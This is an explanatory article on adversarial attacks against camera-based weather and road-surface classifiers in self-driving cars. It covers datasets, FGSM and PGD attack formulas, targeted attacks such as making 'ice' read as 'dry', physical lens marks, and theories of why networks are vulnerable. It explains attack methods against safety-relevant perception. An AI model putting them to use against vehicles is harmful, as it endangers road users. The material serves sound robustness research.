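# Adversarial perturbations of camera-based weather and road-surface recognition in self-driving cars

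## Weather and road-surface labels, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Automated cars, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, have cameras facing the road ahead. Neural networks process the images. These networks are functions that can have many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training on example images. A network can detect rain, estimate how far the camera can see, and classify the road as dry, wet, snowy or icy. The car can then start its wipers, slow down or prompt the driver to take over.

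An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an image that is too small for a person to notice but alters how a neural network classifies the image. Most research on these perturbations in driving concerns traffic signs, object detection or steering. Few attacks on weather and road-surface recognition have been published, so much of what people believe about them is inferred from other tasks, sometimes on weak grounds.

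### From a camera frame to a label

A camera turns light into a grid of pixels. In the usual 8-bit colour format, each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Most classifiers take a small image of fixed size, so software then crops and shrinks the frame. It also commonly divides every value by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1.

Cropping images to the road surface can make a classifier more accurate. In *Assessment of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Road Surface Classification*, Nolte, Kister and Maurer (2018) first trained their networks on whole images, including the sky. The networks overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training images, and accuracy on held-out images reached only 80 per cent. Accuracy rose above 90 per cent when they used only a patch of road, resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

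From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A standard formula, softmax, turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest score becomes the label, and the margin is the difference between that score and the second-highest. For a yes-or-no question, the software instead compares a single score with a threshold. The rain classifier that researchers attacked on a Tesla works this way.

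Some systems never commit to a label. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors*, assign each surface class a nominal friction coefficient (mu, the ratio of the greatest tyre force to the load on the tyre) and take the average, weighted by the probabilities:

μ̂ = Σᵢ pᵢ μᵢ

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a network looks at a wet road and scores it 3.0 for wet, 2.2 for dry, 0.5 for standing water, −1.0 for snow and −1.5 for ice. Softmax gives 64 per cent wet and 29 per cent dry, with a margin of 0.8. Now a perturbation takes 0.5 off the wet score and adds 0.5 to the dry one. The label flips to dry, at 51 per cent. Let the nominal coefficients be 0.9 for dry, 0.6 for wet, 0.4 for water, 0.25 for snow and 0.1 for ice. A car that looks up friction from the label jumps from 0.6 to 0.9.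 A car that uses the weighted average moves from 0.67 to 0.73. An attack success rate, the share of inputs whose label the attack changes as intended, is the same in both cars. (A stronger perturbation, one that pushes the dry probability close to 100 per cent, would bring both to about 0.9.)

A car's camera also captures many frames a second, and a sensible design would not act on a single frame. Nolte and colleagues classified each frame separately and found that errors tended to come in runs of several frames. In some sequences, the labels flickered so much that the classifier was unsuitable for adjusting vehicle control. Smoothing over frames would reduce the flicker and would also require an attacker to keep the perturbation working from frame to frame, which an experiment on single stored images does not test.

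### Two labels and two datasets

A weather label is the class or score that a network gives a frame for weather (clear, rain, snow or fog). A road-surface label is the class it gives the road ahead, such as dry, wet, snow or ice, sometimes with the road material. The two often differ even when both are correct, because a road can stay wet for an hour after rain stops, and traffic can keep a road clear of snow while it is still falling.

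*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is a common source of weather labels. It contains 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each, collected from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators labelled the weather in the frame at the tenth second of each video as clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy, foggy or undefined. The dataset's first baseline network averaged about 50 to 60 per cent accuracy across the weather and scene classes. A network of the same design labels the weather correctly in about 81 per cent of frames. The difference is probably due to the rare classes, which count as much as clear sky in an average over classes.

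The tags have weaknesses that affect anyone attacking or defending a classifier trained on them. *Weather Classifier*, a personal write-up of one such network, found so few foggy frames that it merged them into "undefined", a class made up mostly of night scenes with no visible sky. The weather tag also doesn't describe the road surface, and many frames tagged rainy or snowy show no wet or snowy road. *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset* fixes some of these problems for roughly 80,000 of the images by labelling sky, precipitation, road and whether the windscreen is clear separately.

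For road surfaces the large public collection is the Road Surface Classification Dataset. Zhao (2022), in *RSCD*, describes 1 million images of 240 by 360 pixels in 27 classes. According to the dataset's own page, *Road Surface Classification Dataset*, the team drove about 700 kilometres of road in Beijing between January and July 2022 with a camera on the bonnet, and cut out patches of the surface that the tyres would cross. People labelled the patches by hand. Each label combines up to three properties:

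- friction level: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow or ice
- material: asphalt, concrete, mud or gravel
- unevenness: smooth, slight or severe

There are 27 classes because the annotators did not give every surface all three labels. Dry, wet and water each combine with asphalt and concrete at three levels of unevenness, which makes 18 classes. Mud and gravel have no unevenness label, so combining them with dry, wet and water adds 6. Fresh snow, melted snow and ice have no material or unevenness label and add the last 3.

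*RoadFormer* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports a network that reaches 92.52 per cent accuracy on the 27 classes and 96.50 per cent after merging them into dry, wet, water, snow and ice. The share of images it recognises in each class averages only 83.34 per cent, so it misses rare surfaces more often. The dataset's makers note a shortage of rainy-day images and of severely damaged roads. They also drew the test images at random from the same pool as the training images, so a test patch may closely resemble a training patch. Accuracy on an unfamiliar road with another camera could be much lower.

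RoadFormer most often confuses dry with wet and wet with standing water. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators, who have no sharp boundary between these labels. An attack that changes "wet" to "water" on a borderline patch therefore produces a disagreement that could also arise between two careful annotators. Changing "ice" to "dry" is a clearer error, but a single success rate for all classes counts both changes the same way.

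### What the label is for

Older methods estimate the friction coefficient, mu, from the car's wheel speeds and accelerations, so they detect a change only once the tyres are on the new surface. Nolte and colleagues argued in 2018 for using a camera because it captures the road ahead, which lets the controller prepare for a wet or snowy patch and the trajectory planner allow for it before the car arrives. Their better network classified six surfaces with 92 per cent accuracy. Even without an attacker, it sometimes classified wet asphalt or dirt as asphalt, a mistake they considered critical because it leads the car to overestimate its grip.

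The racing system of Wu and colleagues is a current version of the same idea. A small network trained on RSCD makes a first guess of friction from the camera, which sets the initial value of the peak-friction parameter in a tyre model. An optimiser then corrects the model using the car's motion. Wu and colleagues treat the camera's guess as a statistical preview, not a measurement, because overestimating friction causes slip or instability and underestimating it makes the car needlessly slow. They tested the system only in simulation.

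A production car may use the label for much less. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) describes present automatic emergency braking as a calculation from the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them, with dry-road friction assumed so as to avoid false alarms. In a car built that way a false "dry" changes nothing in the braking calculation, because the system assumes dry anyway. (The remedy that the paper explores works from vehicle signals and needs no camera, so pixel changes would not touch it.)

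Weather labels can also be used to decide whether the automation should be running at all. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including weather, that it is designed for. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that at the time, the operators of the Mcity shuttle in Michigan stopped service when rain or snow kept the wipers running continuously, and General Motors prohibited using its Super Cruise system in rain, sleet, fog, ice or snow. If a camera network made that decision automatically, a false "clear" would keep the system driving in conditions it wasn't designed for, while a false "rain" would only take it out of service.

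### Separate classifier, shared network, end-to-end driving

What a perturbation can affect depends on where in the software the label is produced. The simplest arrangement uses a separate network for each type of label. RoadFormer, for example, classifies only the road surface. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes 2022 work by Khan and Ahmed, who labelled the same roadside images from Wyoming for both weather and surface and trained a separate model for each. Both models reached at least 97 per cent validation accuracy. An attacker who wants consistent false labels, such as clear weather and a dry road, has to make both models misclassify the same image.

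*Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (Demetgul and Lazarova Molnar, 2025) proposes a separate surface classifier with a further, unintended safeguard. The system uses weather-station data and a light sensor to determine the weather, and on that basis chooses whether a camera or an accelerometer classifies the road. Altered pixels could corrupt the camera-based classification but not the choice of sensor. The five classes cover types and conditions of paving, and none covers wet or icy roads.

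*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict 12 attributes, with 53 classes in total, from one image. Weather type, visibility and ground condition (dry, wet or snowy) each have their own small classifier on top of shared layers, so a further attribute adds only about 33,000 to 66,000 weights to a network of some 2.4 million. The models score above 96 per cent on the team's own test images (by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) and above 78 per cent on outside datasets without retraining. Because every classifier uses the same shared features, a perturbation aimed at ground condition may also change the predictions for visibility and weather type. That could help an attacker, or it could reveal the attack by producing an odd combination of predictions.

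An end-to-end driving network maps the image directly to a steering angle or another command. It has no weather label, and whatever it has learned about rain stays implicit in its weights. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) attacks a network of this kind with synthetic fog and measures how much the steering angle changes. The result doesn't show how often a weather classifier would have labeled the same frame foggy.

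### The formal definition

Write x for an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and f(x) for the label that the network gives it. Let f(x) be correct to begin with. An adversarial perturbation with budget ε (epsilon) is a list δ (delta) of n numbers for which

- x′ = x + δ, with every entry of x′ still between 0 and 1
- |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n
- f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The budget caps the change to each entry separately and doesn't limit how many entries change. The attack in the last line is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance and needs f(x′) = t. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) draws this distinction for traffic signs. For road surfaces, the targeted version is usually the greater concern, since "wet" to "dry" and "wet" to "snow" both count as untargeted successes but have opposite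 effects on how the car drives. In terms of scores, an attack succeeds when it pushes the correct class's margin below zero. Attackers usually use the network's responses to choose δ. Some calculate how each pixel affects the scores, while others try changes, often random ones, and keep those that lower the margin.

The smallest budget that can change a stored 8-bit image is ε = 1/255, or about 0.004. It lets each value move by one step, so a mid-grey of 128 can become 127 or 129 or stay the same. No one looking at the picture would see the difference, but an RSCD patch has 240 × 360 × 3 = 259,200 values, and the attacker can choose the direction of each one. At ε = 8/255, each value can move by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the full range, and a patterned change may begin to show on smooth areas such as sky or clean asphalt. ε limits the size of the change and is only a proxy for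 its visibility.

Three details complicate comparisons between papers. Changes smaller than half a step disappear when software rounds the image back to 8 bits. Many networks rescale their inputs a second time, which makes an epsilon quoted in those units look larger than it is. Researchers also often add δ after cropping and resizing, so they perturb the 224-by-224 input rather than the camera's frame. When the frame itself is altered, resizing averages neighbouring pixels and can weaken or erase the pattern.

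### What the attacker knows and can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate its gradients, the rate at which each score changes with each pixel value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs, which may be all the probabilities or only the final label, and has to submit many variants and compare the results. Black-box attacks with invisible changes exist for traffic signs. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists one, the Adaptive Square Attack, in its survey. The distinction is less firm for a car on sale, because an attacker can buy one and try to extract the network from its computer.

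Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access, regardless of how much the attacker knows. A digital attack changes stored pixel values, while a physical attack changes the scene, the lens or the sensor, and the camera then records the result.

| Where the change enters | What the attacker needs | Does a per-pixel budget describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image in memory | Write access to the car's computer or to the link from the camera | Yes, exactly |
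| Lens or windscreen | Brief contact with the car | Poorly: a mark alters few pixels, but by a lot |
| Sensor | A light or signal aimed at the camera | Poorly: the effect depends on exposure and timing |
| Scene | Access to the road or roadside | Poorly: distance, angle and daylight alter it in every frame |

Only the first row fits the definition, and it requires the most intrusive access. Radio links may make that access easier to get, because, as *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) points out, a car that communicates with other vehicles and roadside equipment offers more routes to its sensors. But someone who can change images inside a car's computer may well be able to interfere with the brakes directly, and would have little need for a subtle pattern of pixels. *A-BDD* (2024), which introduces a set of driving images with synthetic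 weather, attributes the car industry's limited attention to adversarial attacks mostly to a similar doubt that the attacks come from realistic threat models. It also predicts that the EU AI Act and the safety standard ISO PAS 8800 will revive interest.

### Noise, real weather and poisoned data

Random noise can have the same epsilon as an adversarial perturbation, but it raises the scores at some pixels and lowers them at others, so the effects largely cancel. In an adversarial perturbation, the sign of the change at each pixel is chosen so that the effects add up. A network that still classifies images correctly under noise of a given size may therefore fail against an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

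Real bad weather changes the image far more than any imperceptible attack and involves no attacker. It also changes the correct weather or road-surface label, so a classifier that switches from "clear" to "fog" when fog rolls in is working correctly. This makes some of the vocabulary in the literature misleading. *A-BDD* reports training a weather classifier on real photographs and fooling it with synthetic weather, meaning that the classifier found rain or fog in pictures to which the team had added it. Under the definition above, this is not an adversarial perturbation, because the label matches what the picture shows.

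Some adversarial patterns imitate weather. In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) draw marks resembling rain, snow or hail on a camera lens to mislead image classifiers. The marks are visible, but the researchers expect them to arouse no suspicion because they look natural. This is a different kind of stealth from a small epsilon, and showing it requires evidence of how people interpret the image.

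In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training images, their labels or the weight updates, so that the trained network misclassifies unaltered frames. An adversarial perturbation leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the network's input while the car is driving.

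## Theory: why a tiny change to many pixels can flip a label

Researchers still disagree about why imperceptible changes fool image classifiers. Most start from an explanation that requires only a weighted sum, not a neural network. This explanation also led to the standard attacks.

### A weighted sum of many pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For an image x with n values, the score is

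s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "wet" and a negative one "dry". A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ, whatever the picture shows. The budget limits each δᵢ to between −ε and +ε, and the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The most that one value can add is ε|wᵢ|, which takes a change of +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The worst case is therefore

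max w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), with δ = ε·sign(w)

and reversing every sign moves the score equally far the other way. If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes that small. Each weight on its own hardly does, but the sum can.

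A classifier of this kind for a colour RSCD patch of 240 by 360 pixels takes 259,200 input values. In this example the weights are invented, and each is either +0.005 or −0.005. A photograph of a dry road gets a "wet" score of −2.5, which the two-class form of softmax, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts to a probability of 0.08. The sizes of the weights add up to 1,296, so with ε = 1/255 the attacker can move the score by up to 1,296/255, or about 5.1. This raises the score to +2.6 and the probability of "wet" to 0.93.

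If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one step, the changes are just as large, but their effects nearly all cancel. The score then typically moves by about 0.01 (√259,200 × 0.005/255). Choosing the signs deliberately moves it about 500 times as far.

The attacker in this example needs to move only 127,500 of the values, just under half, by one step each to bring the score to zero. Equivalently, no perturbation with a budget below 0.49/255 can flip this label. This guarantee follows directly for a linear classifier, but a deep network requires special methods, called certified defences.

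A pixel value already at 0 or 255 can move only one way, so an attacker has fewer ways to change overexposed glare and black shadow. With more than two labels, the attacker targets the margin between two of them, and the difference between their weights replaces w. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class at once.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.005, which probably overstates how far an attacker can shift the score. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that weights get smaller as images grow. Engineers usually start training with random weights whose variance is 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the worst-case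 shift grows as ε√n instead of in proportion to n. For the RSCD patch, that means weights near 0.002 and a shift of 2.0. The dry road's score would rise from −2.5 to −0.5, which is not enough to flip the label, though a budget of 2/255 would be.

| Image size (colour) | Values | Shift at ε = 1/255, every weight 0.005 | Shift at ε = 1/255, every weight 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 180 | 64,800 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
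| 240 × 360 | 259,200 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 480 × 720 | 1,036,800 | 20.3 | 4.0 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for almost all the feedforward architectures then in use, but only for untrained networks. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training and weakened as they increased regularisation, the penalties that discourage a network from reacting strongly to its input.

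### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Near any one image, though, its gradient does the same job. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around the image and applies the worst-case formula once:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss J, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability.
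2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Training uses the same procedure to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to the image and clip any value that has left the valid range.

The formula is x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). The last step, clipping, is optional in some software. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a widely known collection of attack code that offers clipping as a setting.

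FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for the invented wet/dry classifier because the gradient of the loss is a multiple of w. For a deep network, the result is only an estimate of the worst case, based on the gradient at the original image.

The loss also influences which wrong label comes out. With the usual loss, −log p for the correct class, the gradient works out as

∇J = Σᵢ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

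where z are the logits. Each wrong class pulls on the image in proportion to the probability it already has. In a picture that a network scores as 64 per cent wet and 29 per cent dry, with 7 per cent for everything else, "dry" supplies about four fifths of the pull if the gradients are of similar size. Untargeted FGSM will therefore tend to push an image into the neighbouring label. To get "dry" for an icy road, an attacker would normally compute the loss for "dry" instead and subtract the signed gradient, which lowers that loss.

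### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller stride and recalculates the gradient each time. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, who credit the method to 2018 work by Madry and colleagues, write one round as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For a per-pixel budget, Π clips each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

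Stevinson and colleagues used a step size of ε/4, 50 steps and five restarts. With ε = 8/255, each step would change a pixel value by two 8-bit levels. A value that starts at 128 could go to 130, 132, 134 and 136. Another step to 138 would exceed the budget, so the projection would return it to 136. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the value starts to fall. Unlike FGSM, PGD can change direction in this way, which is useful only because a deep network isn't linear. On the invented classifier, PGD would arrive at the same perturbation as FGSM and take longer.

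The meaning of a PGD result can depend heavily on the attack's settings. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied FGSM and PGD to camera frames from a small robot car, with an object detector as the target, and PGD did more damage. They used ten steps of 0.01 and budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. At the smallest budget, a single step already reaches the limit, so a later step can only leave a value there or move it back by the full 0.01. Al Islam and El-Wakeel also equate their budgets with 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but 0.04 is 10.2/255, about a quarter more than 8/255, which matters when comparing their results with those of other papers.

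Both methods are white-box attacks, since they need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning it also fools the real one. If PGD finds a perturbation that changes a label, the network is certainly vulnerable. But neither method searches every possible perturbation, so PGD may fail to find one that exists.

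### How far the linear explanation holds

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a stronger claim than that a linear approximation is useful to attackers. Common building blocks such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, are designed to behave linearly because that makes networks easier to train.

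Their best evidence is how well FGSM works, even though it takes little computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error misclassified 99 per cent after FGSM at ε = 0.25. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. (This change, a quarter of the full pixel range, is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.) On an ordinary photograph, changing pixel values by one 8-bit step was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

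Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε along the FGSM direction for a single digit and plotted the logits. The lines were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. This counts against an older idea that adversarial images sit in tiny isolated pockets. It also helps to explain transfer. If a whole region of images fools one network, and another network has learned roughly similar weights, the same image will probably fool both. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size. These networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of FGSM images, as one would expect if random signs mostly cancel.

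Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of local linearity. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions and changes slope at their borders. They wrote an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line between two images. If the linear explanation were exactly true, the line from an image to its FGSM version would stay in one region, but it crossed many. For normally trained networks in one set of results, the median FGSM line crossed borders 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed them no more densely than the random one. They also compared slopes across regions and found that the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250 per cent on average.

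Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines, so the robust networks were more linear. This weakens the claim that too much linearity causes the vulnerability. The gradient is still useful to an attacker, though. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracked its measured vulnerability, and that first-order predictions matched their experiments. An attacker only needs the gradient's signs to be right often enough for the total change in the score to be positive. The linear formula therefore gives good directions for an attack but doesn't reliably predict how far the score will move for any given image.

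Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the derivation. If the weights keep their size while the image grows, the perturbation's effect and the score it has to overcome both increase with n, and their ratio stays the same. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about 50 times as many, and trained linear classifiers on both versions. Fooling 99 per cent of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. This need not contradict the square-root law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, because Tanay and Griffin's classifiers were regularised, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the effect of image size vanish under strong regularisation.

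They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and gives all the pixels on the right nearly equal weights. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which a person sees as a real change of class.

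The derivation doesn't show that large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the invented wet/dry classifier. Suppose half of its weights are positive and half negative, and the picture is mid-grey. The positive weights add 0.005 × 0.5 × 129,600 = 324 to the score, and the negative ones subtract about as much. The score of −2.5 is the small difference between these sums, and a perturbation only has to change that difference. In the black-and-white problem nothing cancels. The scores of the two classes are about 5,000 apart, and a budget of 1/255 moves them by 20. Whether a linear classifier is fragile therefore depends on the size of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) compared with the usual gap between the classes, not on the number of pixels alone.

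Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can lie very close to the photographs. Photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly on that sheet even if its boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the sheet, and a small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. They showed that for linear classifiers the tilt can become arbitrarily steep without reducing accuracy, as long as it follows a pattern that hardly varies in the data. For instance, if the training photographs of wet and dry roads barely differed in some fine pattern of pixels, a classifier could give that pattern a large weight, and an attacker could then add the pattern to an image. Stronger regularisation reduced the tilt in their experiments. For deep networks, the explanation remains more an intuition than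 a measured result.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced the fault to the data rather than to the classifier, where the explanations so far place it. They argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people can't make sense of and small changes can destroy. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't stop it from relying on these features, and an adversarial perturbation works by replacing those of the true class with those of another.

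In their best-known test, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels all looked wrong to a person. In a road version of the test, a researcher would perturb each photograph of a dry road imperceptibly until a network classified it as wet, then label it "wet", and do the reverse with photographs of wet roads. The researcher would then train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues did this with standard image datasets, and the new network learned to classify unaltered images correctly. Nothing a person would see in the training images could have taught it this, so the perturbations must have carried useful information about the classes.

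They also made the opposite kind of dataset, keeping only the features that survive perturbation. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), networks trained on it in the normal way were fairly robust. The same paper questions how real the fragile features are, since the experimenters extracted them from networks trained on labelled images. A pattern might be useful to networks trained that way without being a general property of, say, wet asphalt.

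Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest another explanation for the mislabelled-data result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, in which a perturbation partly activates many of the network's useful feature detectors at once. A new network could learn from that mixture of features even if the data contained no special set of fragile patterns. The test shows that perturbations carry information about the class, but not where that information comes from.

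If Ilyas and colleagues are right, two companies that train different road-surface networks on RSCD would pick up many of the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation made for one network would often work on the other. Higher test accuracy wouldn't help, since a network can achieve it by using those patterns.

### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis's reading depends on an idea from research into how networks store information. A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and many researchers think that each property the network has learned to recognise corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs more, it has to use directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. To read off how strongly feature j is present, later layers in effect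 compute

reading of j = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

where a is the strength of each feature and v its direction. The second term is interference. In a normal image few features are active at once, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many features a little. If 100 features each overlap with "wet" by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.2, the reading for "wet" rises by 1.0 although nothing in the picture looks wetter. It is the same arithmetic as in the weighted sum of pixels, applied to features inside the network.

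Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when the features were rarer, and vulnerability mostly rose with the packing, apart from a dip at one arrangement. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the packing, so in the toy networks packing and vulnerability each affected the other. Gorton and Lewis then fitted sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a layer's output into separate features, to ResNet18, a real image classifier. The outputs of attack-resistant versions were easier to break down, which they took as a sign of less packing. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features in the final stage as unaltered images did. But no one has a way to change the packing in a real network directly, so they couldn't test whether it causes vulnerability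 there. They accept that other causes may contribute.

Stevinson and colleagues made a sharper prediction. In a small linear network, where V turns inputs into the compressed layer and w_c is the direction that the network reads for class c, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k under a limit on its total length is proportional to

Vᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In other words, the attacker should change each input according to how much its direction overlaps with the line from one class to the other. PGD doesn't use this formula, yet its perturbations matched the formula's closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. The true class in this task could be recalculated after every attack, and an attack counted as successful only if the true class hadn't changed. When Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension,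 they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the training data left the networks free to arrange their features in any order, only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on a second trained from a different random start. That rose to 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement.

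The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and narrowed the layer before the final one. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7 per cent accuracy against 89.3 per cent for the wider one. Versions built on another architecture kept more of their accuracy and still showed overlap rising as the layer narrowed. In networks without an artificial bottleneck, stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.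 This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's result that more regularisation helps, although a linear classifier has no hidden layer to compress.

Stevinson and colleagues say that interference is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. It is unclear how much interference a road-surface network would have. The 27 RSCD classes, or five after merging, fit easily into the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 passes to its last layer, so lack of space wouldn't force "wet" and "dry" to overlap there. Earlier layers may be more crowded. In the experiments on photographs, classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", also ended up with overlapping directions, and "wet" and "water" could well do the same.

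### Are weather and road-surface labels especially exposed?

None of these theories was developed for weather or road-surface labels. Such labels might be easier to attack than object labels, partly because of the image features the networks use.

In *Machine Learning Models for Road Surface and Friction Estimation using Front-Camera Images* (2018), Roychowdhury, Zhao and colleagues at Volvo Cars trained several networks to sort frames from 48 YouTube videos into dry, wet, slush, and snow or ice. They inspected one network's feature maps, which show where its early layers respond, and found that the texture of the road, the sky and the surroundings all contributed. Based on this finding, they built a much simpler classifier that divided each image into four regions (road, sky, and surroundings above and below the horizon) and described each region with 15 numbers for colour and texture. Using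 these 60 numbers, it reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for the best network.

The simple classifier's mistakes also support this. It mistook a shadowed dry road for a wet one and misjudged a picture of standing water with the sky hidden. But the team identified the important regions from feature maps and didn't test the effect of removing the sky. They also seem to have split the data by frame rather than by video, with 40 to 100 frames from each clip, so the sky may have been useful partly because it identified the clip. Nolte and colleagues had reason to suspect a similar problem, since they got better results after cutting out the sky.

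If the label depends on texture across the whole frame, an attacker seems to have one advantage over someone attacking an object detector, and possibly a second. Fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which a small per-pixel budget can add or remove, whereas the outline of a lorry involves large contrasts. The attacker's small changes may also add up over more pixels, but this is less certain because an object detector also responds to pixels around the object, and an attacker can change those too.

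The labels are also graded, unlike stop signs and speed limits. A road dries gradually from wet to damp to dry, so some frames are bound to lie close to the boundary between labels. With the invented classifier, flipping the label of a damp road that scores −0.3 takes only 6 per cent of the shift that a budget of 1/255 allows. A high success rate on such borderline frames would be weak evidence of danger, though, and turning "ice" into "dry" requires a much larger shift.

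Dependence on the whole image can also protect a label. Fresh snow is far brighter than asphalt over thousands of pixels, which makes the pair resemble Tanay and Griffin's black and white halves. If a network relied on average brightness, a budget of 8/255 could move that average by only 3 per cent of the full range, far less than the difference between snow and bare road. The same limit applies to the standard deviation of brightness within a region. Wet and dry asphalt differ less in brightness, so a network needs texture more to separate them, and the argument that road-surface recognition is especially vulnerable to small perturbations is strongest for this pair.

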